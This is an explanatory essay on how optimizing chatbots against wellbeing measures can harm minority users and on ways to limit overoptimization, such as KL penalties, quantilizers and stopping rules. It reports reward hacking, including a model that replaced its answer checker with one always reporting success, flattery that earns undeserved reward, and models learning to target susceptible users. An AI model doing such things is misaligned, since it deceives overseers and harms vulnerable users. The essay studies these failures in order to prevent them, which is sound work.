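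The break reminders OpenAI has added to long ChatGPT sessions may be easier to accept. Some of Vecchione and colleagues' participants wanted their conversations to have a natural end. Their diaries recorded sessions of up to four hours, and several complained that the chatbot kept asking questions after they had tried to stop. A break reminder could help these people, but their complaints suggest it would be more direct to stop ending every reply with a question. There is little evidence on whether break reminders change how people feel or what they do next.

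### Grading whether a referral fits

A developer could make the formula less profitable by grading replies in pairs. For another part of their study, Benson and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of short accounts in which the same things happen, but the person copes reasonably well in one version and shows signs of depression or anxiety in the other. A grader could reward the difference between the two referral rates:

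| Policy | Referrals when distressed | Referrals when coping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refers | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Never refers | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Refers selectively | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

A line that appears in every reply adds nothing to the score under this rule. But the difference weights missed cases and false alarms equally, so a developer worried about suicide would still want to penalize missed cases more heavily. A model might also learn to react to words that the people who wrote the distressed versions tended to use.

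The rubric could then check whether a referral accounts for what the user has said about cost, location or help they have already tried. This would penalize the chatbot that kept recommending professional help to someone whom a crisis line had just failed. This item is harder to grade automatically, and a chatbot could satisfy it by repeating the user's circumstances before giving the usual advice.

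Tang and colleagues' participants wanted chatbots to ask what they meant before redirecting them. A single question might have shown that the man who found that one drink now made him tired was talking about getting older and not asking for medical advice. But if the rubric gave a point for every clarifying question, training could produce a chatbot that asked everyone who mentioned a drink whether they were safe.

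## Users harmed by a measure that improves on average

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot update that encourages lonely users to see their friends. On a ten-point wellbeing questionnaire, 95% of these users gain 0.2 points and 5% lose 2 points. The average change is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 2 = +0.09, so the developer releases the update. One of the users who lost 2 points might be housebound, and the chatbot now reminds them every day that they can't go out to see friends.

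Further training on the average would make things worse for that person. Suppose each new round adds the same amount of encouragement, with the same effects. After three rounds, the average is up by 0.27 points and the smaller group has lost 6 points. In practice, most users would benefit less and less as the encouragement became tiresome. But training would keep adding more until their gain per round fell to about 0.105 points, below which it would no longer offset the smaller group's loss.

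If the housebound user has mentioned their situation, though, the model can learn to suggest a video call instead of the in-person visit it suggests to other users. Harm is therefore most likely when the model can't detect how a user differs from others, or when the score doesn't correctly reflect what that difference means for the user's wellbeing.

### Replies that help most people

The housebound user is a hypothetical example, though a disabled participant in Tang and colleagues' interviews made a similar complaint about being told to take a walk. The evidence is better for people whose family or friends are the problem. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ and 13 other users of earlier chatbots. They found that the chatbots sometimes responded as if a user's surroundings were friendly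 when they were hostile. One participant, whose parents and friends had rejected him for being gay, said that when he complained about someone's homophobia, the chatbot might suggest talking to that person, which would be good advice for many family quarrels.

Some straight participants liked generic replies that listed many options, but LGBTQ+ participants with questions about their identity often found such replies frustrating. The lack of personalization bothered 15 of the 18 LGBTQ+ participants and 5 of the 13 others. The sample was small and came from a few online forums, but a developer who averaged the two groups' ratings would have missed this difference.

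Advice can also fail to fit a user's culture. In interviews for *The Typing Cure* (2024), one participant said using ChatGPT was "like chatting with a person in California", and another found that its recommendations wouldn't have worked in her family. But a bisexual participant whose parents made discriminatory remarks thought ChatGPT's American outlook might make it more accepting of her. Adapting replies to the norms of each user's country could therefore harm someone who came to the chatbot to get away from those norms.

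Where therapy carries a stigma, following a referral may put someone's reputation at risk. None of these studies measured how referrals affect such users, so this is only a plausible case.

### Answers and habits with more than one meaning

For example, a bereaved person and someone who has hated their job for years might both rate their lives at 3 out of 10, then at 6 a week later. The worker may have found a way out of the job, while the bereaved person may just be having a better day, or may have learned to hide their grief from a relentlessly cheerful chatbot that responds badly to it. A reward based on the increase would be the same for both.

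Concrete questions, which are harder to inflate than questions about satisfaction, have the same problem. Turna, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Real world evidence for altered communication patterns in individuals with autism*, tracked the smartphones of 27 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults for four months. Both groups spent about 27 minutes a day in communication apps, but divided the time differently:

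| Minutes a day | Autistic adults | Non-autistic adults |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly spoken, such as phone calls | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| Mainly written, such as email and texts | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Mixed, such as WhatsApp | 21.5 | 18.3 |

A questionnaire that counted phone calls would make the autistic adults in the study look isolated, although they spent as long in these apps as anyone else. This shows that rarely calling anyone is weak evidence of loneliness. The study can't show that typed conversation is better for autistic people, because it was small, covered only Android phones and didn't measure wellbeing.

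Heavy chatbot use can likewise have different causes. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) lists benefits that autistic users report, such as rehearsing difficult conversations and softening blunt messages to colleagues. These uses may help them stay in touch with people. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user says that chatbots help with panic attacks better than humans do. Another says they depend on chatbots so much that seeking help from friends, family or professionals has become harder. Stigma is another cause. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a cross-cultural study, reports that people readily tell a chatbot sensitive things because they don't fear being judged.

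Low use is just as ambiguous. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 60 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others about 15 situations in which someone might ask a chatbot for advice. Some LGBTQ+ respondents turned to chatbots because they lacked money or supportive people, and some thought a chatbot might be less biased than the people they knew. Yet LGBTQ+ respondents were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation (95% interval from 18.6 points less to 0.5 more). Their reasons for not using one included worries about sycophancy and effects on their thinking. A developer who took low use as a sign that people had good support would be wrong about some of them.

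### What pooled preferences do to a minority

The developer in the opening example knew how much each group gained or lost. Training on comparisons discards that information, because a rater says only which of two replies is better.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyze what happens when raters' choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects their feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. Suppose a user has quarreled with their parents. One reply suggests talking it over with them tonight, and the other first asks whether home is safe. The values below are invented:

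| Reply | Value if home is safe (95% of users) | Value if it isn't (5%) | Average value | Users who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to your parents | 1.0 | −5.0 | 0.70 | 95% |
| Ask whether home is safe | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.905 | 5% |

The second reply is better on average, but the first wins 95% of comparisons. The usual reward model assumes that the probability of preferring reply *a* to reply *b* is

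P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*))

where *r* is the score. To fit these comparisons, it must score the first reply higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Training then makes that reply more common, even for the people it endangers.

Now suppose that users with unsafe homes only found the first reply dull, and valued it at 0.8 instead of −5. Its average value would be 0.99, so it would then be the better choice. But every comparison would come out as before, so no method could distinguish the two cases using comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can always identify the option with the higher average value, even with unlimited comparisons.

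One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but could be very costly for students who need the money.

With more than two replies, the result isn't simple majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

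| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. A would have won without C, so a developer can change which group's preferred reply wins by choosing which replies to compare. Here the rule helps a 40% minority, but it depends only on rankings, not on how much anyone has at stake.

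The proofs assume unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, so they describe only a tendency in real training. Pooling is also harmless in some cases, such as when hidden differences act like ordinary noise with the same spread for every reply, because the scores then rank replies by average value. Training on numerical ratings would preserve the size of gains and losses only if a two-point drop meant the same thing for everyone.

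### Clinicians disagree too

A developer could ask experts to write one rubric for everybody instead of polling users, but the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. How much better that is than chance depends on how often they approved replies. Two clinicians who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so 71–77% would be moderately better. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be hardly better. OpenAI doesn't give the approval rates, but describes the reliability as "fair".

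A model that perfectly satisfied one of these clinicians would probably still give some replies that another would reject. A model with high compliance on OpenAI's rubric therefore follows one way of settling such disagreements.

Careful raters also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about those on ADHD, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points on a five-point scale.

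Interviews suggested why the psychiatrists disagreed. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and not try again. The third emphasized culture, and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The third rated 92% of replies 2 out of 5 for how well they acknowledged such limits, and gave the same rating to 96% of the replies that the first psychiatrist rated 4. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, a rating that neither psychiatrist gave those replies.

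One of the psychiatrists said that "the same response might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another", and that raters imagine different patients. Some of the raters' disagreement may therefore reflect real differences between users. Jafari and colleagues point out that the choice of standard also determines who bears the risk. A chatbot that quickly ends a conversation and refers the user elsewhere may hurt people with little access to care, while one that does so too slowly may hurt people in a crisis.

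Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, and a more specific rubric can produce much better agreement. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), trained clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations for safe handling of suicide risk, with three clinicians on each. They were unanimous on 74.7% of ratings. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.15 for a similar statistic in Jafari and colleagues' study. (The researchers and clinicians worked at Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric.)

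Part of the improvement probably comes from asking about observable behavior, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. But the rubric also settles some disputes in advance. For example, chatbots lose points for not reminding users that they are AIs, and Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed most about a similar point. Clinicians can agree that a reminder is missing and still disagree about whether the user needed one. Even specific criteria don't always produce consensus. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), ten clinicians rated chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health. After two calibration sessions, they still found it hard to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety.

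### Reporting results by group

The simplest remedy is to publish the change for each group of users as well as the average. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial needs roughly 8,000 people in each arm to detect an average gain of 0.09 points reliably. About 400 people in each arm would belong to the 5% who lose 2 points, and the standard error for that group would be only about 0.14 points. Any trial large enough to detect the average gain could therefore easily detect this loss too, provided somebody had recorded who belonged to the group.

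The main difficulty is identifying which users belong to a vulnerable group. Age and country are easy to record, but whether someone is housebound or afraid of their family is not, and asking everyone would be intrusive. A partial substitute is to report how many people got much worse in each arm of a trial, as Luettgau and colleagues did with their screening questions for depression and anxiety. This can reveal that an update hurts some users, but not which ones.

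### A floor for the worst-off group

Reporting a loss doesn't prevent it. A developer can also reject any model that hurts a group too much. Let *W*_g(π) be the average measured wellbeing of group *g* under policy π, *p*_g the group's share of users, π₀ the current policy and δ the largest loss the developer will accept. The rule is then:

maximize Σ *p*_g *W*_g(π), subject to *W*_g(π) − *W*_g(π₀) ≥ −δ for every group *g*

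With δ = 0.5, the update in the opening example fails because one group loses 2 points. Suppose another version asks about people's circumstances before suggesting a visit, and raises the larger group's score by 0.15 points and the smaller group's by 0.10. It passes, and its average gain of about 0.15 is also higher than the original update's 0.09.

A stricter rule considers only the group that is doing worst:

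maximize min_g *W*_g(π)

Maximizing the score of the worst-off group can leave everyone else much worse off than they could be. This rule would select a model that leaves every group at 5.11 over one that leaves the worst-off group at 5.10 and all the others at 7. A floor with some tolerance δ avoids this, but choosing δ is partly an ethical decision.

Noise is another problem with setting a floor on each group's change. Suppose the 8,000 people in each arm fall into twenty equal groups and the update has no effect. The lowest measured change would still average about −0.26, so a floor at zero would block nearly every harmless update. Training directly on the lowest score would keep targeting whichever group had scored low by chance. The floor also protects only the listed groups, and only on the chosen measure.

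Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a version that needs no group labels. Their model predicts a range of values for each reply instead of a single score, so the developer can favor replies whose low-end value is acceptable. If the model learned the true values in the quarrel example, the 1st percentile would be −5 for "talk to your parents" and 0.9 for the question about safety, so the developer would choose the question. At the 10th percentile, the developer would choose the suggestion to talk, because only 5% of users are in danger. The cutoff therefore has to be lower than the share of people at risk. A model trained only on comparisons also can't distinguish a reply that endangers a user from one that bores them, so this method is better at finding disagreement than at measuring how much is at stake.

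### Personalization and its costs

A chatbot that knows its users' circumstances doesn't have to give everyone the reply that works best on average. Zhang, Sun and colleagues designed Echo-N1 to infer each user's personality and sensitivities from the conversation, because one user may find a reply engaging that another finds intrusive.

Such inferences can turn into stereotypes. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two courses of action in everyday situations, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Across 345,000 replies, the models often gave more cautious advice to autistic users. On average, they were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation when the user disclosed autism. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, advised declining 74.4% of the time with the disclosure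 and 15.5% without it.

The 11 autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed had mixed views of such advice. One appreciated not being pushed into something that would lead to burnout. Another said it was "keeping you safe" but "not helping you be you". Adapting advice to a label therefore doesn't remove the original problem, because advice that suits autistic users on average can still fail many of them.

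Useful personalization may also require the chatbot to infer someone's disability or sexuality, or whether they are in danger at home. A gay participant in Ma and colleagues' study stopped trusting his mother after she went through his belongings. A stored profile could itself put someone in his position at risk. The same information would also help a model single out susceptible users, as Williams and colleagues' models learned to do.

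Letting users set their own preferences avoids much of the guessing about their needs. Besides choosing a general mode, a user could tell the chatbot once that they can't go out, or that it shouldn't suggest contacting their family. This depends on users knowing what helps them and finding the setting. A person in danger may not want to write down the reason for a preference. The default will also still apply to everyone who never changes it.

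### When an average gain is enough

A company with 100 million users could fairly object that every large update harms someone. In the opening example, 95 million people gain a total of 19 million points and 5 million lose a total of 10 million points. Keeping the old model would deny the larger group a real benefit, and a rule against harming anyone would block nearly all improvements, including those that make the model safer.

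This argument is strongest when the losses are small, can be reversed, and fall on different people each time. Over twenty such updates, a person who lost once would gain 19 × 0.2 − 2 = 1.8 points overall. If the same 5% lost every time, they would soon reach the bottom of the scale.

The conclusion also depends on how much weight a loss gets. Anyone who thinks a point lost by the harmed group matters more than 1.9 times as much as a point gained by the others should reject the update. That isn't an extreme view if the people who lose were already badly off, or if a drop of 2 points could mean a crisis. The measured gain may also be too high. If half of the harmed users stop answering the questionnaire, the reported average gain rises from 0.09 to about 0.14.

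Even someone who cares only about the total should compare the update with its alternatives, not just with the current model. Some vaccines cause serious allergic reactions in rare cases. Doctors still give them because the benefits are much larger, but they ask about allergies first. In the example, asking whether someone can leave the house before telling them to see friends helped both groups and raised the average more.

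## Limiting how hard the measure is optimized

Each round of training that rewarded encouragement to go out left the housebound user worse off, so a developer might train less. This makes sense because a measure that tracks wellbeing across ordinary replies often fails on unusual ones, and light training produces fewer of those. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep training light, some with mathematical guarantees. How much they help depends on the starting model and on whether raising the measure generally improves wellbeing at first.

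### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

The usual method subtracts points when the model's replies drift from those it gave before training. It measures the drift by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one, then for a given prompt

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

where the sum runs over all possible replies *y*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting model gave some reply half the time and the trained one always gives it, the policy has moved log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the starting model gave it once in 1,000 times, the policy has moved 6.9 nats.

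Training then maximizes

average of *r*(*y*) − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

where *r* is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, replace *r*(*y*) in the objective with β log[*Z* π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)], which is the same formula rearranged. The objective becomes β log *Z* − β D(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*.

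So each reply's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. The better-scoring reply becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 0.1, and 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.01.

In the example with replies A, B and C from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reply C was the least acceptable but earned the highest reward. The starting model rarely gave C, so a penalty for departing from that model can discourage that reply despite its high reward.

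| Penalty strength β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.55 |

A moderate penalty nearly eliminates B while keeping C rare, and acceptability approaches the 0.88 that removing B alone would give. With a weaker penalty, C dominates. The average reward rises with each row, so a developer who saw only that column would have no reason to stop at the third row.

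### How quality changes with distance

Most later research on this question starts from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used in this optimization.

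They optimized both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model drafts *n* replies and the proxy picks its favorite. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

- best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

with different values of *a* and *b* for each method and each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The second can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

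For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, which are invented but convenient values:

| Drafts | KL (nats) | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The true score peaks at 4 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 148 drafts, and falls back to its starting value at 16 nats. This curve is probably the best argument for gentle optimization. Picking the best of three drafts gets more than half of the maximum gain, and picking the best of 16 gets 90% of it. A developer can therefore stop well short of the peak and still get most of the gain, whereas going far past the peak can erase it.

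The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly. For any values of *a* and *b*, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-*n*. But reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide to the safe number for the other.

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their runs. When they added it, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance.

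More preference data also led to better gold scores and less overoptimization, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how large the KL budget should be for a given number of comparisons. Follow-up data on people's lives would probably be scarce, which is a reason to keep the budget small.

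According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy's errors about the very best replies do much more damage than its errors elsewhere. If a proxy ranks these replies wrongly, results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. Training directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work in which such methods got worse in a similar way at higher KL budgets.

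### A rule for when to stop

If training helps at first and hurts later, it would be useful to know in advance when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward is a direction through this solid, and θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

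Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face, which no policy can cross, and continues along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. Each turn may also point the path in a direction that lowers the true reward.

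Suppose a developer knows that θ is at most 30°. In a two-dimensional version, with the proxy rising by 1 per unit of distance at first, the possible changes are:

| Stretch of the path | Angle from the proxy's direction | Rise in proxy | True reward, worst case | True reward, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the solid | 0° | 1.00 | +0.87 | +1.00 |
| Along the first face | 45° | 0.71 | +0.26 | +0.97 |
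| Along the second face | 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | +0.77 |

The rule is to stop training once the proxy's rate of increase falls below sin θ times its initial rate, here 0.5. Training would stop before the second face. This guarantees that the true reward never falls during training, as long as it lies within 30° of the proxy. But if the true reward lies on the favorable side, the developer misses further training that would have increased it, as the last column shows.

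In Karwowski and colleagues' simulated worlds, the rule prevented every decline, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

For a chatbot, nobody knows this angle, and estimating how often a policy produces each conversation would take substantial resources and give noisy results. A weak measure of wellbeing would also allow little training. For example, at an angle of 73°, the rule stops training as soon as the proxy's rate of increase falls below 96% of its initial value, which would usually happen at the first face.

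### Choosing at random from the best replies

A quantilizer limits optimization without a penalty. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, which introduced it in *New paper* (2015). The method starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the replies a person or an existing model would give. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

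The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The top fraction has a total probability of *q* under the ordinary distribution. To make probabilities within it add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by *q*. Everything outside it gets zero. No reply therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before.
2. Let *h*(*y*) be the harm that reply *y* does, which is zero or more. The expected harm is the sum of each reply's probability times its harm.
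3. No probability in this sum has grown by more than a factor of 1/*q*, and no term is negative, so the sum can't have grown by more than 1/*q* either.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary replies does serious harm. With *q* = 0.01, the rate can rise to at most 1 in 100, which happens if all the harmful replies are in the top 1%. A maximizer has no such limit, because it gives the top-scoring reply every time, even if that reply is harmful. The limit holds even when no one knows which replies are harmful, which is useful for wellbeing, where harm may not appear for weeks.

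Best-of-*n*, the simplest form of gentle optimization, has a similar limit. A harmful reply can be chosen only if it is among the drafts, so picking the best of 100 makes harm at most 100 times as likely as with a single draft. This guarantee becomes useless as the number of drafts grows.

A limit of 1 in 100 might be acceptable for slightly annoying replies, but it would be terrible for encouragement to self-harm. The limit also covers only one round of selection. A model that repeatedly imitated the top sixteenth of its own conversations, somewhat as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, could make harmful ones 16 times as common after one round, 256 times after two and about 4,100 times after three.

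Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simulated control tasks with proxies that could be gamed. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop along, but it earned a higher score the further it leaned forward. An ordinary optimizer learned to lean over and fall. Quantilizers learned from the human demonstrations with the best proxy scores. They avoided the worst failures and beat the optimizers in all three tasks. One quantilizer, which used the top 1% of demonstrations, also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but only in the robot task. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, so the proxy added nothing useful.

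### Errors that defeat a KL penalty

A KL penalty has no built-in limit like the quantilizer's, and it can fail when the grader makes rare but very large errors. For example, a grader might usually give scores near zero but malfunction on one in a million of the starting model's replies and give 10,000. A policy that produces this reply once in 1,000 times gets an average score of 10, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006 nats. If scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, raising the average to 10 would take about 50 nats. The first policy barely differs from the starting model and helps users no more than it did, even though it appears to be a large improvement.

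*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores are heavy-tailed, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the score, such a policy may be no better for users than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, however, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

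Kwa and colleagues then checked two openly available reward models. Scores on ordinary text looked approximately normal, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing high enough to matter. These results don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason for it is that errors aren't independent of quality, because whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the reply worse. Flattery would be an obvious example.

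Most wellbeing measures avoid the heavy-tailed version of the problem because their scores are bounded, as with a mood score from 0 to 100 or an answer on a seven-point scale. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic failure of this kind. But bounding a reward causes trouble if the true stakes are unbounded. They give the example of a stock-trading program whose rewards have a ceiling and a floor, so it has no incentive to account for enormous gains or losses. Similarly, a suicide and a disappointing week could both get the lowest score on a wellbeing questionnaire. For wellbeing, the greater worry is therefore probably extreme harm that the score can't capture.

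Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a stricter penalty based on another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) − 1]

KL divergence uses the logarithm of how much likelier a reply has become, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself. The difference is large for rare replies:

| Change to the policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
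| Gives only the better half of its ordinary replies, each twice as often | 0.69 | 1 |
| Raises one reply from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 100 |

A KL penalty is slightly smaller for the second change than for the first, even though the second relies on a reply the grader has probably rarely seen.

The chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward across the starting policy's behavior. If both are measured in standard deviations, then

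true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

Suppose ρ = 0.3 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.15 standard deviations. If χ² is 100, the formula gives a lower limit of about −28, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. The weaker the correlation, the closer the policy must stay to its starting point. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this principle.

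In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, a larger reward model again provided the score treated as true. The starting model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Any sensible penalty was far better than none, but the choice between them made little difference. The team chose the best strength for each penalty using the true score, which a developer working on wellbeing can't do during training.

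### Tests since 2025

The early experiments used small or old models, but newer work suggests something similar. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to replace the program that checked its answers with one that always reported success. Without a penalty, up to 49.8% of its responses did this while giving a wrong solution. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within three percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper's own regularization method stopped the cheating and kept the gain in accuracy.

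Miao and colleagues similarly argue that a penalty on each token, or piece of a word, restricts a model too much, so they instead penalize replies that look unusual in the reward model's internal representation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward regions where small changes to the model barely affect its reward, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. This method worked better than a KL penalty in several experiments, including one in which it prevented a model from exploiting the language model that graded its mathematics.

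Overoptimization can also happen quickly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model was trained against a proxy that had learned to predict an expert model's numerical scores. The model overoptimized the proxy within 200 steps, and did so again each time the researchers updated the proxy with fresh scores. Overoptimization was much less of a problem when the proxy also learned from the expert's written comments. So a developer may have to check for decline very often, and improving the proxy may help more than training the model more gently.

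None of these results concerns users' wellbeing. The closest experiments trained on simulated emotions. Feng and colleagues compared their assistant before and after training on sentiment alone, but didn't test it at points in between. In Echo-N1, gentler ways of computing the reward delayed hacking but didn't prevent it.

### Gentle training on a wellbeing measure

Light training should help most against extremal failure. In the earlier example, where too much validation became harmful, a policy that stays close to familiar replies would reach a validation level near 3. The real benefit there is 2.1, slightly below the peak of 2.5, and the policy would avoid the harm caused by excessive validation.

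But if optimizing the measure lowers wellbeing from the start, there is no peak at which to stop. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for advice about conflicts that users approve of, and the approved replies make people less willing to apologize when they should, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest. Then even the first step of training does harm, and gentler training only reduces it. In the best-of-*n* formula, *a* is negative in this case, and the best number of drafts is one.

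The methods also preserve the starting model's faults. Suppose a model flatters 70% of the time and is frank 30% of the time, and a good new reward scores frankness 0.1 higher. Training would raise the share of frank replies only to 54% with β = 0.1, and to 34% with β = 0.5, because the penalty that prevents new faults also slows the repair of existing ones. A quantilizer's guarantee wouldn't limit the flattery, since 100 times the starting rate of 70% is far above 100%. Miao and colleagues' check for unusual replies wouldn't help either if the flattery or preachiness was already common. A developer would need to fix the starting model, for instance with good examples of frank replies, before limiting how far training can move it.

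Averaging the KL divergence over all prompts, as developers usually do, can also hide large changes for a few users. Suppose a policy moves 4 nats for the 2% of users who are easily misled and doesn't change for anyone else. Its average divergence is only 0.08 nats, but a 4-nat shift can make a once-rare reply routine for those users. Williams and colleagues' models learned to target such a group. A separate limit for each prompt would protect these users better.

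Small changes can also add up over months. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the same ambiguous romance in ten separate chats, and the starting model gives an easy reassurance half the time. The chance of ten reassurances in a row is about 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 optimizes only mildly, since it can at most double the chance of any reply. But if reassuring replies always score in the top half, the user gets reassurance in all ten chats. Doubling the chance of reassurance in each chat has made the harmful pattern about 1,000 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

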